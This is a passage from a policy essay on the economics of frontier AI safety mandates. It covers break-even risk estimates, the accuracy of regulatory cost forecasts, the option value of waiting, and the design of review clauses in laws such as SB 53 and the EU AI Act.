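| 0.01 per cent | Impossible, since removing all of it would not be enough |

Break-even analysis therefore narrows the argument about how dangerous AI is, but doesn't remove it. People who put the risk at 1 per cent and people who put it at 5 per cent can both support this mandate if they think it would work moderately well. But someone who puts the risk at 0.01 per cent should oppose the mandate however well designed it is, unless it has other benefits.

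The cost has to include more than compliance. If the mandate also delayed useful products worth $2 billion a year, the required reduction would rise to 0.25 percentage points. The result also depends on the chance that the mandate does anything at all. If there is only a one-in-five chance that developers will invent the safeguard it demands, the $500 million version has to cut the risk by 0.25 percentage points when it succeeds. (This assumes that developers spend the money either way.)

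### Forecast and actual costs

Costs are easier to estimate than the probability of a catastrophe, but cost forecasts have often been wrong. In 1973, Chrysler estimated that the emission rules would cost the equivalent of roughly $5,300 a car in 2002 dollars, about four times the highest estimate that Chen and colleagues cite for the controls on a 1981 car. The comparison is a little unfair to Chrysler because its figure included the cost of driving the car.

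Quotations like Chrysler's are a biased sample, since people remember the forecasts that proved absurd. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) more systematically compares forecast and actual costs for 28 rules, many of them American environmental and workplace regulations. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three.

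The total costs were lower than forecast largely because the rules achieved less than expected, so they are weaker support than they seem for the view that regulation usually costs less than people fear. Regulators had misjudged what firms would have done anyway, and some firms hadn't complied. For rules from the two main American agencies in the study, regulators underestimated the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, about as often as they overestimated it. If an agency expects 1,000 factories to spend $1 million each and only 600 do, the total cost is 40 per cent below the forecast, but so is the number of factories that became cleaner.

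Forecasters consistently overestimated the cost per unit of rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, and unexpected innovation was an important reason. This is mildly encouraging for a mandate that lets developers choose the method and charges them for each point of shortfall. But forecasters can overestimate benefits too. *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), a US Office of Management and Budget review of 47 federal rules, found that agencies had overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs more often than they had underestimated it.

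A legislature that halves an industry's cost forecast because such forecasts are usually too high should check whether it has been equally sceptical about the benefits. There doesn't seem to be any forecast of developers' costs under the frontier AI laws. A mandate could at least require each developer to record its planned safety spending before the law takes effect, so that later researchers could separate the costs the law caused from spending already planned.

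### The case for waiting

If the evidence is this poor, a government might prefer to wait for more. Reason Foundation, for example, praises SB 53 for building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". The economic argument for waiting is that it has option value, because a government can still act later but can't recover money that firms have already spent to comply with a mandate.

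Suppose a mandate would have a one-time cost of $4 billion, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger is serious. The mandate would prevent $10 billion of expected harm if the danger is serious, including $1 billion in the next two years, and none otherwise. Acting now is worth 0.5 × $10 billion − $4 billion, or $1 billion on average. If the government could learn the truth by waiting two years, it would impose the mandate only if the danger was serious. Waiting would be worth 0.5 × ($9 billion − $4 billion), or $2.5 billion on average.

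But delay closes off options too, an argument in the spirit of Collingridge. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. If a mandate passed two years from now could prevent only half of the remaining $9 billion of harm, waiting would be worth just $250 million, and the government should act now. Waiting is better here only if the later mandate could still prevent more than $6 billion of harm.

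Waiting is also worthwhile only if it produces evidence. If the government knew no more after two years than it does today, a mandate would be worth $500 million on average instead of $1 billion. The government would learn very little from the absence of incidents alone, and companies have limited reasons to disclose bad news voluntarily.

This is the best argument for a cheap disclosure law in the meantime. It can help officials learn more while they wait, without committing the industry to an expensive design, provided they can check what companies tell them. The states' frontier laws are so similar, and bind so many of the same companies, that Congress may learn less from them than from a few deliberately different ones, although CSIS describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" trying different approaches. A national law that overrode the states early would end even those comparisons.

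I think the case for waiting is weak when a danger could kill thousands of people, unless the government is gathering evidence and has decided in advance what finding would make it act. If it hasn't decided that, it will always have a reason to wait for the next study.

### Review clauses

A review clause requires someone to re-examine a law after a set time. SB 53 has a modest one, under which California's Department of Technology makes annual recommendations. These could keep the law's thresholds current, but the department can suggest new definitions without assessing whether the law has made any model safer.

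The EU's clause is broader and slower. As adopted in 2024, Article 112 of the AI Act required the European Commission to evaluate the whole law and report on it by August 2029, then every four years. The five-year wait for the first full report is longer than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, so the report may describe models that nobody uses any more.

The right deadline varies across the four steps of the chain. Officials could check compliance every year, because the documents already exist. Changes in developers' behaviour and in the safety of their models might take two or three years to appear. No practical deadline would be long enough to show a drop in catastrophes, so reviewers should use minor incidents instead and acknowledge that these may be only loosely connected to the larger risk.

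The review also needs a baseline, which someone has to collect before the mandate starts. A legislature could require large developers to keep working copies of the models they released in the year before it takes effect. Evaluators could later run the same new, secret test on the old and current models, and developers could not have trained either set for it. The results would show whether the models had improved, but evaluators would still have to work out how much of any improvement would have happened without the law.

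Some legislatures go further and make a law expire unless they renew it. This forces a decision, but it works poorly for technology forcing, because a developer that expects a mandate to lapse in three years has less reason to begin five years of research. A safer design would keep the duty in place and use the review to change the pass mark or the test, with enough notice for developers to adjust. Before anyone knows which side the results will favour, the legislature could also name the results that would trigger a change, such as outside testers still breaking most models' safeguards after three years.
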